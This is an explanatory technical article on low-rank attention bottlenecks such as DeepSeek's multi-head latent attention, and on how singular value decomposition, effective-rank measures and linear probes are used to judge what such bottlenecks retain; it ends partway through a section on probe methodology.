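# Singular value decomposition and linear probes as tests of what a low-rank attention bottleneck keeps

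## What a low-rank attention bottleneck is

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers. Its attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. A low-rank bottleneck is a linear map inside such a layer whose output has fewer dimensions than its input, so it loses the information along some directions of the input. Designers accept this loss because smaller vectors require less memory and computation.

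Exactly what the bottleneck loses is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it with two tools that need little compute. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into separate directions and measures how strongly the matrix transmits each one. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a frozen model's internal vectors to test whether they encode a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech. Both tools can mislead, often because "keeps" has several meanings for a map of this kind.

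### One attention head

The vector that a transformer carries for each token from layer to layer is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. An attention layer does this with several heads working in parallel. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input for token $t$, which in most current models is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and let $d$ be its width. A head computes three linear projections of it:

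$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The query $q_t$ represents what the token looks for, the key $k_t$ what other tokens' queries match against, and the value $v_t$ what the token passes on. Each matrix has $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns, where the head size $d_h$ is usually far smaller than $d$. The head takes the dot product of token $t$'s query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

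$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads into one vector, multiplies that by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream.

### Rank, and the directions a matrix maps to zero

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its output can take. It cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. A matrix with fewer rows than columns therefore sends some non-zero inputs to zero. All the inputs that a matrix sends to zero make up its null space, whose dimension is the number of columns minus the rank.

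For example, the map $(a, b, c) \mapsto (a+b,\ c)$ takes three numbers to two. It sends both $(5, 1, 2)$ and $(4, 2, 2)$ to $(6, 2)$, so no later computation on $(6, 2)$ can recover which was the input. The map's null space is the line spanned by $(1, -1, 0)$. Any input is the sum of a part in the null space, called the discarded component, and a part perpendicular to it. For $(5, 1, 2)$, these parts are $(2, -2, 0)$, which the map sends to zero, and $(3, 3, 2)$, which determines the output.

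Every attention head contains a bottleneck of this sort. Written out in terms of the inputs, the score between two tokens is

$$q_t^\top k_j = x_t^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j$$

The matrix in the middle is $d \times d$, but its rank is at most $d_h$, because a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) point out that a head with $d_h$ below $d$ therefore cannot represent the plain dot product $x_t^\top x_j$, a natural way to compare two tokens that takes every coordinate into account. The same limit holds for the values, because everything a head writes back to the residual stream has passed through $d_h$ numbers.

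The limit may not restrict the layer as a whole. In the standard design, the number of heads times the head size equals $d$, so the heads' keys together contain as many numbers as the input, and one head can keep a direction that another drops.

### The shared latent

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) removes that escape. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI introduced it in its DeepSeek-V2 model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations again for the larger successor. All heads of a layer build their keys and values from one compressed vector, the latent:

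$$c_t = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(W^{DKV} x_t\right)$$

$$[k^C_{t,1};\, \dots;\, k^C_{t,n_h}] = W^{UK} c_t, \qquad [v_{t,1};\, \dots;\, v_{t,n_h}] = W^{UV} c_t$$

$$k^R_t = \mathrm{RoPE}\!\left(W^{KR} x_t\right), \qquad k_{t,i} = [k^C_{t,i};\, k^R_t]$$

The down-projection $W^{DKV}$ compresses the token's vector into a latent. RMSNorm divides the latent by the root mean square of its entries, which erases its overall length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Counting dimensions does not capture this small further loss. The up-projections $W^{UK}$ and $W^{UV}$ expand the normalized latent into a key and a value for each of the $n_h$ heads.

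The last line of the equations concerns position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on it. MLA computes a small separate key for this purpose from $x_t$ rather than from the latent, and attaches the same copy to every head's key. Because the keys built from the latent are not rotated, the model can fold $W^{UK}$ into the query projection and compare queries with latents directly, without rebuilding the keys of earlier tokens. Rotating those keys would put a position-dependent matrix between $W^{UK}$ and the query projection, which would prevent the folding.

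Queries go through a separate latent, which the model does not need to store. For each past token, it stores only $c_t$ and $k^R_t$. In DeepSeek-V3, the input has 7,168 dimensions, the key-value latent has 512 and the rotary key has 64, so the model stores 576 numbers per token per layer. Full keys and values for its 128 heads of size 128 would take 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many. However, a single matrix now determines which directions of the input the values of all 128 heads can depend on. Each head still has its own 128-dimensional bottleneck inside the shared 512-dimensional one.

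In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter transformer with MLA, using a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional latent. Its down-projection is a $128 \times 512$ matrix, so its rank is at most 128 and its null space has at least $512 - 128 = 384$ dimensions, or exactly 384 if the rows are linearly independent. The projection therefore maps at least three quarters of the input dimensions to zero before any keys or values are computed. Fewer than 128 directions may matter in practice, and measures of effective rank try to capture this by summarizing how many singular values count.

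The rotary keys are computed directly from $x_t$, not from the latent, and in S and colleagues' equations each of the 8 heads has its own rotary key of 16 numbers. Up to 128 of the 384 lost directions could therefore still affect which tokens a head attends to, but not what it copies from them. The loss also affects only that layer's keys and values. The residual stream carries all 512 dimensions past the layer, and the next layer has a different down-projection with a different null space.

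### Which models use it

MLA has spread well beyond DeepSeek, though it is far from universal. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model for personal devices, with latent sizes copied from DeepSeek-V3. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) keeps the compression and adds a gate between the heads' output and the output matrix. In a controlled comparison, the gate raised an average benchmark score from 49.86 to 50.33. For the larger releases of 2026, most of the following counts come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the most convenient secondary source.

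| Model | Date | Attention layers with MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM | December 2025 | 32 of 32 |
| GLM, 744 billion parameters | June 2026 | 78 of 78 |
| Instella-MoE | July 2026 | 27 of 27 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 24 of 93 |
| Tencent, 770 billion parameters | August 2026 | 78 of 78 |
| Ling, 560 billion parameters | October 2026 | 9 of 72 |
| Mistral, 1 trillion parameters | October 2026 | 72 of 72 |
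| Meituan, 1.6 trillion parameters | November 2026 | 76 of 76 |

The GLM, Tencent, Mistral and Meituan models combine MLA with sparse attention, in which each query attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Kimi K3 and the Ling model use MLA in a minority of layers and a recurrent form of attention that needs less compute in the rest. DeepSeek's own V4 (April 2026) has moved on to further compression that Raschka labels "MLA-style". Many other models released in the same months, including some from Meta and MiniMax, instead use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and value head without a common latent.

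The latent is 512 wide in DeepSeek-V3, Youtu-LLM, Instella-MoE and the Ling model, even though their total parameter counts range from a few billion to 671 billion. The width therefore looks more like a setting inherited from earlier models than a requirement established by measurement. The rotary key varies more across models. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 has no positional encoding anywhere, so a finding about how MLA separates content from position in one model may not hold in another.

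### The cost of low rank

Concern about rank in attention predates MLA. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) compared the size of a head's projections with the sequence length $n$. They considered tables of attention weights that have one positive weight for every pair of tokens, with the weights for each query summing to one. They proved that if the projection size is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any such table, some choice of query and key matrices produces it exactly. If the projection size is below $n$, there are inputs and tables for which no choice works.

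The positive half holds because, when the token vectors are linearly independent, the two matrices can be chosen to give any scores. If the scores are the logarithms of the desired weights, suitably scaled, softmax returns those weights. A counterexample with two tokens, whose one-dimensional vectors are 1 and 0, proves the negative half. The query of the token at 0 is 0 whatever the matrices are, so both its scores are 0 and softmax gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5. No choice of matrices can give that token weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

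As evidence, they retrained BERT-large, a 2018 language model with a width of 1,024, using different numbers of heads while keeping the parameter count at 336 million. Most of the pre-training used sequences of 128 tokens, which matches the head size when there are eight heads. Going from 8 heads to 32, which cuts the head size from 128 to 32, lowered the score on the question-answering test SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.45 and accuracy on the inference test MNLI from 85 to 84.4. These drops agree with the theorem in direction but are small for a fourfold cut in head size.

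The theorem is now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek-V3 handles sequences of up to 128,000 tokens with queries and keys of 192 numbers per head, including the rotary part. This falls short of the theorem's condition by a factor of several hundred, but the model still works. The theorem is about producing every possible attention pattern, and a language model needs only the patterns that help it predict text.

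Kuang and colleagues instead compare the head size with the dimension of the input, which is closer to what a bottleneck does. Their test is in-context regression. Each prompt contains a series of vectors $x_i$, each followed by the number $w^\top x_i$, where the weight vector $w$ is unknown and fixed within the prompt. The prompt ends with a new vector, and the model must predict its number. They trained six-layer transformers with eight heads, varied the width and the head size, and measured the error after about twice as many examples as input dimensions, which is enough to determine $w$ exactly. Across model sizes, the transformers became accurate only once the head size was nearly as large as the input dimension.

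The failure makes sense because $w$ can point in any direction, so no direction of the input can be discarded. Kuang and colleagues cite a similar, earlier proof by Amsel and others that a single attention layer cannot find the nearest neighbour of a point on a high-dimensional sphere, even approximately, unless the head size grows with the dimension of the sphere.

It is much less clear how far this applies to language, because token vectors may have a great deal of redundancy to compress, while the regression task has none. When Kuang and colleagues turned to language modelling, the gain came from a scoring function that uses more computation for nearby tokens, which is different from raising the rank everywhere. DeepSeek-AI says MLA performs comparably to standard attention. The company is judging its own design, but the number of firms that have since adopted MLA is some evidence in its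 favour. The theorem and the regression experiment also concern only how queries are matched with keys, and don't measure what happens to values or to a latent that all heads share.

### Three meanings of "retained"

Low rank is therefore a problem when the discarded directions contain something the task needs. Determining whether they do in a given model requires defining what it means for a property of the token to survive, and the literature uses "retained" and "preserved" in at least three senses.

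In the weakest sense, a bottleneck keeps a property if tokens that differ in it produce different latents. Suppose the residual stream marks a noun as singular or plural by moving its vector one way or the other along some direction. If that direction lies wholly in the null space of the down-projection, the difference is erased. Otherwise some difference gets through, however faint. This condition is easy to meet. A random direction in 512 dimensions has on average a quarter of its squared length inside any given 128-dimensional subspace, so almost no property is lost entirely unless training has put its direction in the null space.

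In a stricter sense, the bottleneck keeps a property only if a linear classifier can recover it from the latent. For grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural must be large and consistent enough, relative to everything else that varies between tokens, for the classifier to predict number on tokens outside its training data. A latent can contain all the information about a property without meeting this standard. For example, if it encodes number by whether two of its coordinates have the same sign, a linear classifier may do no better than chance.

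The most important meaning for explaining a model's behaviour is that the model uses the property, so that changing it in the latent changes the output. Linear readability does not guarantee this, since the up-projections may discard the direction a classifier relies on, or later layers may not use what the heads pass on. Nor is linear readability strictly required, because softmax and the layers that follow are non-linear, and a model can use information that a linear classifier misses. In their own case, S and colleagues treat a property's availability in the latent as necessary but not sufficient for a particular set of heads to use it. They note that going further would require removing the relevant directions and observing what those heads do.

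## Singular value decomposition: which matrix to decompose and how to read it

The null space of a down-projection contains the directions that it removes completely. Singular value decomposition measures how strongly the other directions pass through, since some may almost vanish. It works on any matrix, so a researcher can apply it to a layer's weights, to the latents the layer produces, to the product of its query and key matrices, or to keys weighted by their queries. Each choice gives a different spectrum, so a conclusion about one matrix can be false for another.

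### The decomposition and the best approximation

Any real matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns equals a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The input directions $v_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The matrix maps an input along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$ and multiplies its length by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The list of singular values is the spectrum, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. For example, the map $(a, b, c) \mapsto (a+b,\ c)$ has singular values $\sqrt{2}$ and 1. It stretches inputs along $(1, 1, 0)$ by $\sqrt{2}$ and preserves the length of inputs along $(0, 0, 1)$.

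The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, often called its energy. Keeping only the first $k$ terms of the sum gives the truncated SVD, $W_k$. The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 states that no matrix of rank $k$ or less is closer to $W$ in total squared error:

$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(B) \le k} \lVert W - B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert W - W_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i^2$$

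Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The truncated SVD also minimizes the worst-case error, which is the largest factor by which $W - B$ can stretch a unit vector. To see why, note that a matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$ sends a subspace of at least $n - k$ dimensions to zero, while the first $k+1$ input directions of $W$ span $k+1$ dimensions. These dimensions add up to more than $n$, so the two subspaces share a unit vector. $B$ sends that vector to zero, and $W$ stretches it by a factor of at least $\sigma_{k+1}$. The worst-case error is therefore at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, and the truncated SVD achieves this bound.

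The theorem guarantees the best reconstruction of whatever matrix the researcher decomposed. It does not guarantee that this was the right matrix.

### Weights against activations

The SVD of the down-projection $W^{DKV}$ shows how strongly the layer transmits each input direction, but not how much the model's inputs vary along it. Accounting for that variation can reverse the ranking of directions.

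The matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ multiplies the first input coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 0.01 and 4, the output variances are $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$ and $1^2 \times 4 = 4$. The first direction therefore has $100/101$, or 99%, of the weight energy but only 20% of the output variance. Compressing this layer to rank one by truncating $W$ would keep the first direction and lose 80% of the output variance.

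If the inputs have covariance matrix $S$, the outputs have covariance $W S W^\top$. Its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal directions, match the squared singular values of $W$ when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but generally not otherwise. If the actual inputs have mean zero, the best low-rank approximation for them comes from decomposing $W S^{1/2}$ instead of $W$. In the example, this matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, which reverses the order of the two directions.

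Researchers usually work with the latents directly, without computing the covariance. They run the model on some text, stack the latents of $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix, subtract the average latent from every row, and decompose the result. Each squared singular value divided by $N$ is then the variance of the latents along one direction. This is principal component analysis. Its result depends on the text as well as the model, so the spectrum may differ between program code and novels.

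Subtracting the average, or centring, can change which directions dominate the decomposition. The two latents $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have 99% of their energy in the first coordinate, where they do not differ. After centring, only the second coordinate is left. Removing the average also makes sense for attention, because the average cannot help a head distinguish one token from another. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. Adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to every output, because the attention weights sum to one.

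Even a correct activation spectrum measures only variance, and a low-variance direction may still carry a property that the model needs.

### When a spectrum is arbitrary

Decomposing one factor of a product raises a further difficulty. Leave out MLA's normalization for a moment, so that the keys are $W^{UK} W^{DKV} x_t$, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix of the latent's size. Then

$$W^{UK} W^{DKV} = \left(W^{UK} A^{-1}\right)\left(A\, W^{DKV}\right)$$

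and the same substitution works for the values. A model with the new matrices computes the same keys and values from every input, but its latents are different. If $W^{DKV}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $A$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, the new down-projection is the identity matrix, and its spectrum is $(1, 1)$ instead of $(10, 1)$. The latent variances of 1 and 4 become 0.01 and 4. In a bottleneck with nothing between its two projections, then, neither the spectrum of the down-projection nor the variances of the latents are determined by what the layer computes.

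The RMSNorm between MLA's projections removes most of this freedom. It rescales each latent according to its length, so inserting $A$ before it can be undone afterwards only if $A$ changes the length of every latent by the same factor. The only matrices that do this are rotations and reflections multiplied by an overall scale. Rotations and reflections leave singular values unchanged, and the scale multiplies them all equally. The relative sizes of the singular values of $W^{DKV}$ are therefore a real property of an MLA layer, unlike in low-rank schemes without a normalization.

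The learned constants by which RMSNorm multiplies each entry leave a small ambiguity. Doubling one constant and halving the matching column in both up-projections doesn't change what the layer computes, but it does change the spectra of the up-projections and of the latents after the constants. Measuring the normalized latents before the constants, and folding the constants into the up-projections, avoids the problem. The input $x_t$ usually carries learned constants from the preceding normalization, and folding those into $W^{DKV}$ changes its spectrum too, so a report of that spectrum has to state whether it includes them.

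### The query-key product

A head's query and key matrices have the same freedom, since only their product affects the scores. Decomposing the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ avoids this ambiguity. Each term of the decomposition pairs a direction the head reads from the querying token with one it reads from the other token, and the singular value measures how strongly the pair raises or lowers the score.

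The product is large (16,384 by 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B), but there is no need to decompose it directly. As the post *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models* explains, one can write $W_Q^\top = U_Q \Sigma_Q V_Q^\top$ and $W_K^\top = U_K \Sigma_K V_K^\top$, which gives

$$W_Q^\top W_K = U_Q \left(\Sigma_Q V_Q^\top V_K \Sigma_K\right) U_K^\top$$

The outer matrices have perpendicular unit columns, so the whole product has the same singular values as the matrix in brackets. That matrix has only as many rows and columns as the head size.

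In MLA, the corresponding product for head $i$ is $(W^{UQ}_i)^\top W^{UK}_i$, where $W^{UQ}_i$ expands the separate query latent into that head's query. This product shows which directions of the key-value latent the head can use for matching. It does not cover the values, so a latent direction that no head uses for matching may still carry content that the heads copy.

This spectrum still comes from weights alone. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, add the data by multiplying each singular value by a measure of how much tokens vary along the two directions that it pairs:

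$$\mathcal{I}_i = \sigma_i \sqrt{v_i^{(U)}\, v_i^{(V)}}$$

Here $v_i^{(U)}$ and $v_i^{(V)}$ are the variances on the query side and the key side. Their geometric mean is zero if either variance is zero. This is right for the key side, because a term with the same value for all keys shifts all of a query's scores equally and has no effect. To test the score, they removed the terms that ranked lowest from four middle layers of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, and measured question answering on the NewsQA dataset. The intact model had an F1 score of 70.81. Ranking by $\mathcal{I}_i$ left 59.77, while ranking by singular value alone left 20.73, even though it kept about ten more terms per head. On an image classifier, the advantage of ranking by $\mathcal{I}_i$ was at most 0.74 percentage points, so how misleading the singular values are depends heavily on the model.

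### Keys weighted by the queries that read them

A researcher can also start from the keys themselves. Decomposing a matrix $K$ of recorded keys gives the best low-rank copy of the keys, but attention only uses keys through their dot products with queries. If the queries hardly vary from zero along some direction, errors in that direction cost nothing. Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026), in *AttSVD*, therefore minimize the error in the scores:

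$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(X) \le k} \lVert Q (K - X)^\top \rVert_F = \min_{\mathrm{rank}(X) \le k} \lVert (K - X)\, C_Q^{1/2} \rVert_F, \qquad C_Q = Q^\top Q$$

The rows of $Q$ are the recorded queries. The two sides are equal because both squared norms equal the trace of $(K - X)\, C_Q\, (K - X)^\top$. The right-hand side is an ordinary Eckart–Young problem for the weighted matrix $K C_Q^{1/2}$. Its solution is the truncated SVD of that matrix, multiplied by $C_Q^{-1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates.

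Suppose the outputs in the earlier example, with variances 1 and 4, are keys with mean zero, and the two query coordinates have mean squares of 16 and 1. The two directions' average squared contributions to the score are then $16 \times 1 = 16$ and $1 \times 4 = 4$. The first direction thus has 99% of the weight energy, 20% of the key variance and 80% of the score energy.

Abdali and colleagues built a synthetic head in which queries read different directions from those in which keys were largest. At rank 4, truncating the raw keys gave a relative score error of 0.976, so the scores were almost entirely lost. The weighted truncation gave 0.267. That case was designed to favour their method, but they found a similar gap in a real head of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. At half the full rank, the error was 0.141 with raw truncation and 0.013 with weighted truncation.

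They treat values similarly, weighting each token's value by the total attention the token receives. On the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, keeping 99.7% of the weighted energy took about 65 of 128 dimensions for keys and about 127 for values. By default, the method uses the largest rank that any head needs, which would raise both numbers, but the difference between keys and values is clear. This difference matters for MLA because one latent has to supply both. Decomposing only the keys could suggest that a latent is wider than necessary when the values need its whole width.

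The method does not centre the keys. In the SmolLM2 head, the leading direction has about 67% of the weighted key energy, but some of that may be an offset common to all keys, which softmax would cancel. So a high share for the first direction of an uncentred spectrum is weak evidence that a head uses few dimensions.

For MLA, we can apply the same weighting directly to latents. A head's content score is the dot product of the latent with $(W^{UK}_i)^\top q_{t,i}$, the query with the up-projection folded into it. Summing the second-moment matrices of these folded queries over all heads gives the weighting matrix for the whole layer's scores.

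### Keys before and after rotation

In models that apply RoPE to the whole key, the spectrum also depends on whether the researcher records keys before or after rotation. For example, two-dimensional keys that all equal $(1, 0)$ have no variance. If each one is then rotated through an angle that depends on its position, over many positions the keys spread around a circle, with a variance of about 0.5 in each of two directions. All of this variance encodes position, because the tokens still have identical content. Rotation does not change the length of any key, so the total energy stays the same. The variance grows because keys that used to point the same way now partly cancel in the average.

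Mu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SALS*, compared keys before and after rotation in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B by counting the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. Rotated keys consistently needed more components in both models, so they compress keys before rotation. Abdali and colleagues work with rotated keys because their weighting uses queries, and the dot products between queries and keys are correct only if both are rotated.

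Unrotated keys are therefore better for studying content, and rotated keys are better for studying the scores the head computes. Because of the rotation, no single query-key product describes a head. The score between tokens a distance $D$ apart uses $W_Q^\top R_D W_K$, where $R_D$ is the rotation for that distance, and the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the case $D = 0$. Sanyal and colleagues note that the rotation acts after the projections, so it cannot raise the rank above the head size or make the head depend on new input directions.

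The spectrum of MLA's unrotated keys does not mix content with position, but it leaves out the separate rotary key.

### Effective rank

Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so their rank in the strict sense is usually just the smaller of their two dimensions. The common measures of effective rank give quite different answers for a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1:

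| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at 90% energy | smallest $k$ with $\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.9 \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | 2 |
| Rank at 99% energy | the same with 0.99 | 4 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \,/\, \sigma_1^2$ | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$ | 1.77 |
| Entropy-based rank | $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 3.36 |

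The squared singular values are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22. The first two hold $20/22$ or 91% of the energy, and the first three hold 95%, so a 99% threshold needs all four. The stable rank is $22/16$, and the participation ratio is $484/274$. For the entropy-based rank, the shares $p_i$ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is $1.75 \ln 2$, so the rank is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.36.

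If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the last three measures all return $k$, but they treat uneven spectra differently. The stable rank depends only on the total energy and the largest singular value, so a single outlier can pull it close to 1. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) uses it to track weight matrices in a study of training instability, where the large outliers are of interest. The entropy-based rank uses singular values without squaring them, which gives small ones much more influence than squaring would. Squaring them would lower the result for 4, 2, 1, 1 from 3.36 to 2.28.

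Papers use the term "effective rank" for different formulas. Abdali and colleagues use it for their energy threshold and credit it to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli, but that paper defines it using entropy. Some papers also plot squared singular values, which makes the same spectrum look steeper. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* does this for GPT-2.

An effective rank also needs a baseline, because random matrices do not have flat spectra. If the entries of a large $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, nearly all its singular values fall between two limits given by the Marchenko–Pastur law:

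$$s\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad s\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

S and colleagues trained a $128 \times 512$ down-projection. For a matrix of that shape, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.5, so the largest singular value is about three times the smallest before any training. The law implies a stable rank of about 57, a participation ratio of about 102 and an entropy-based rank above 120 for the untrained matrix. An effective rank of 57 out of 128 may therefore indicate strong compression or none, depending on which formula produced it.

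### Small singular values in trained weights

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used the random baseline to find where training had changed the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur limits as signs of learning. Query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the upper limit. The attention output matrices stayed much closer to the random spectrum. Some matrices also had singular values below the lower limit, which a search for large outliers would miss.

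They then compared the input directions of each matrix with the principal directions of the activations it receives. In block 10 of BERT, the first matrix of the feed-forward layer had outliers at both ends of its spectrum, and the input directions of these outliers had dot products above 0.5 with some principal direction. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match would be a little above 0.1. However, the measure takes the best match among all principal directions, including those with little variance. A high value therefore shows that training shaped a direction, but it doesn't show that the activations vary much along it.

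To test importance more directly, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of a type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. For query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage, as the usual reading of an SVD would suggest. For the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

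The effect of removing small singular values also depended on timing. Removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, kept accuracy within the spread of five training runs, but removing the same tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Fine-tuning could make up for the loss only if it came after the removal. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values can be discarded safely.

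The results for Pythia's attention matrices don't rule out this effect in MLA, because those matrices are square and a down-projection is not. A random square matrix already has singular values near zero, so a small one after training is weak evidence that training shrank it. In a wide random matrix, all singular values start well above zero, so training has to shrink one to bring it near zero. Llama's key and value matrices are also non-square, and they had outliers below the lower limit that lined up with the activations. Staats and colleagues did not report a removal test for those matrices, so it is still unclear whether the small singular values of a trained down-projection matter.

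A matrix with a random-looking spectrum can still be necessary. In an appendix, they trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a fully trained one. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total from those two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance because its later layers had learned to rely on details of the random layers.

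*SMoA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, concludes from the work of Staats and colleagues that pretrained weight matrices are close to full rank, meaning that nearly all their singular values exceed a small threshold. The same matrices can still have a low stable rank, because stable rank gives little weight to the small singular values that the threshold count includes.

### Low rank after the heads

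Activations can have a lower effective rank than the weights suggest, and the cause may be some distance from where the researcher measures the rank. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from several models, centred them and computed their entropy-based rank. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

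Two further measurements from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B show the same effect, but differ on its size. In the attention output, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 100% in the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Restoring the leading 39.1% of the attention output's directions was enough to recover over 99% of the predictive performance lost by deleting it. The same recovery took 95.3% of the directions for the feed-forward output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

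To find the source, Wang and colleagues separated the heads from the output matrix. If the rows of $Z$ are the joined head outputs and the attention output is $O = Z W^O$ (with tokens as rows, so the matrix multiplies from the right), then the variance of $O$ along a unit direction $e$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(O e) = \mathrm{Var}(Z \hat v) \cdot \lVert v \rVert^2, \qquad v = W^O e, \quad \hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

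The first factor is the variance the heads supply, and the second is how strongly the output matrix transmits it. At the strong end of the spectrum, the variance of the attention output mostly followed the variance supplied by the heads. The decline at the weak end came mainly from the output matrix. One suggested explanation is that heads write into overlapping subspaces, so their sum covers fewer dimensions than the heads could cover separately.

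Randomness in the output matrix could explain part of this. Staats and colleagues found that output matrices stay close to the random spectrum, in Llama-3.1-8B among others. The singular values of a random square matrix range from near zero upwards, so it suppresses some directions even without training. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, its entropy-based rank is about 80% of its width. If the heads' outputs varied equally in all directions, a random output matrix would therefore reduce the effective rank to about 80%. A drop to 60% would require something more, such as uneven variance in the heads' outputs or learned structure in the matrix.

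A low-rank attention output is thus poor evidence about a latent earlier in the layer. A narrow latent also does not limit the output to the same number of dimensions. In DeepSeek-V3, each of the 128 heads forms its own weighted average of the 512-dimensional latents and passes it through its own projections. The heads attend to different tokens, so the sum of their contributions can vary in many more than 512 dimensions. To measure what the bottleneck transmits, researchers have to decompose the down-projection or the latents.

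## Linear probes and the problem of probe capacity

The spectrum of the latents shows how much they vary along each direction, but not what that variation encodes. Linear probes test this using labelled tokens, but their accuracy depends on the probe as well as the latents. Probe capacity is how much a probe can learn or memorise regardless of what the latents encode, and researchers still disagree about how to allow for it.

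### Training a probe

The researcher runs the frozen model on a set of passages, records one layer's latent $c_i$ for every token, and attaches a label $y_i$ to each. The probe then turns a latent into a probability for each of $K$ classes:

$$p(y = k \mid c) = \mathrm{softmax}_k(A c + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ has one constant per class. Training chooses them to minimize

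$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert A \rVert_F^2$$

over $N$ training tokens. The sum is large when the probe gives the true labels low probability. The other term is the regularisation, which penalizes large weights by an amount that $\alpha$ controls. The researcher then measures accuracy on passages that the probe has never seen.

The held-out data should be whole passages rather than individual tokens, because a story repeats its names and phrases, and neighbouring latents share most of their context. If half of a story's tokens are in the training set, a probe can do well on the other half by recognising the story. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoided this when they probed two language models working through problems step by step. They divided the questions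 into five groups, kept all the vectors from one question together, and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. They also chose $\alpha$ by testing candidate values within those four groups, so the scored questions had no influence on it. S and colleagues, who trained their probes on 80% of the tokens from 100 passages, do not state whether they split by passage or what regularisation they used.

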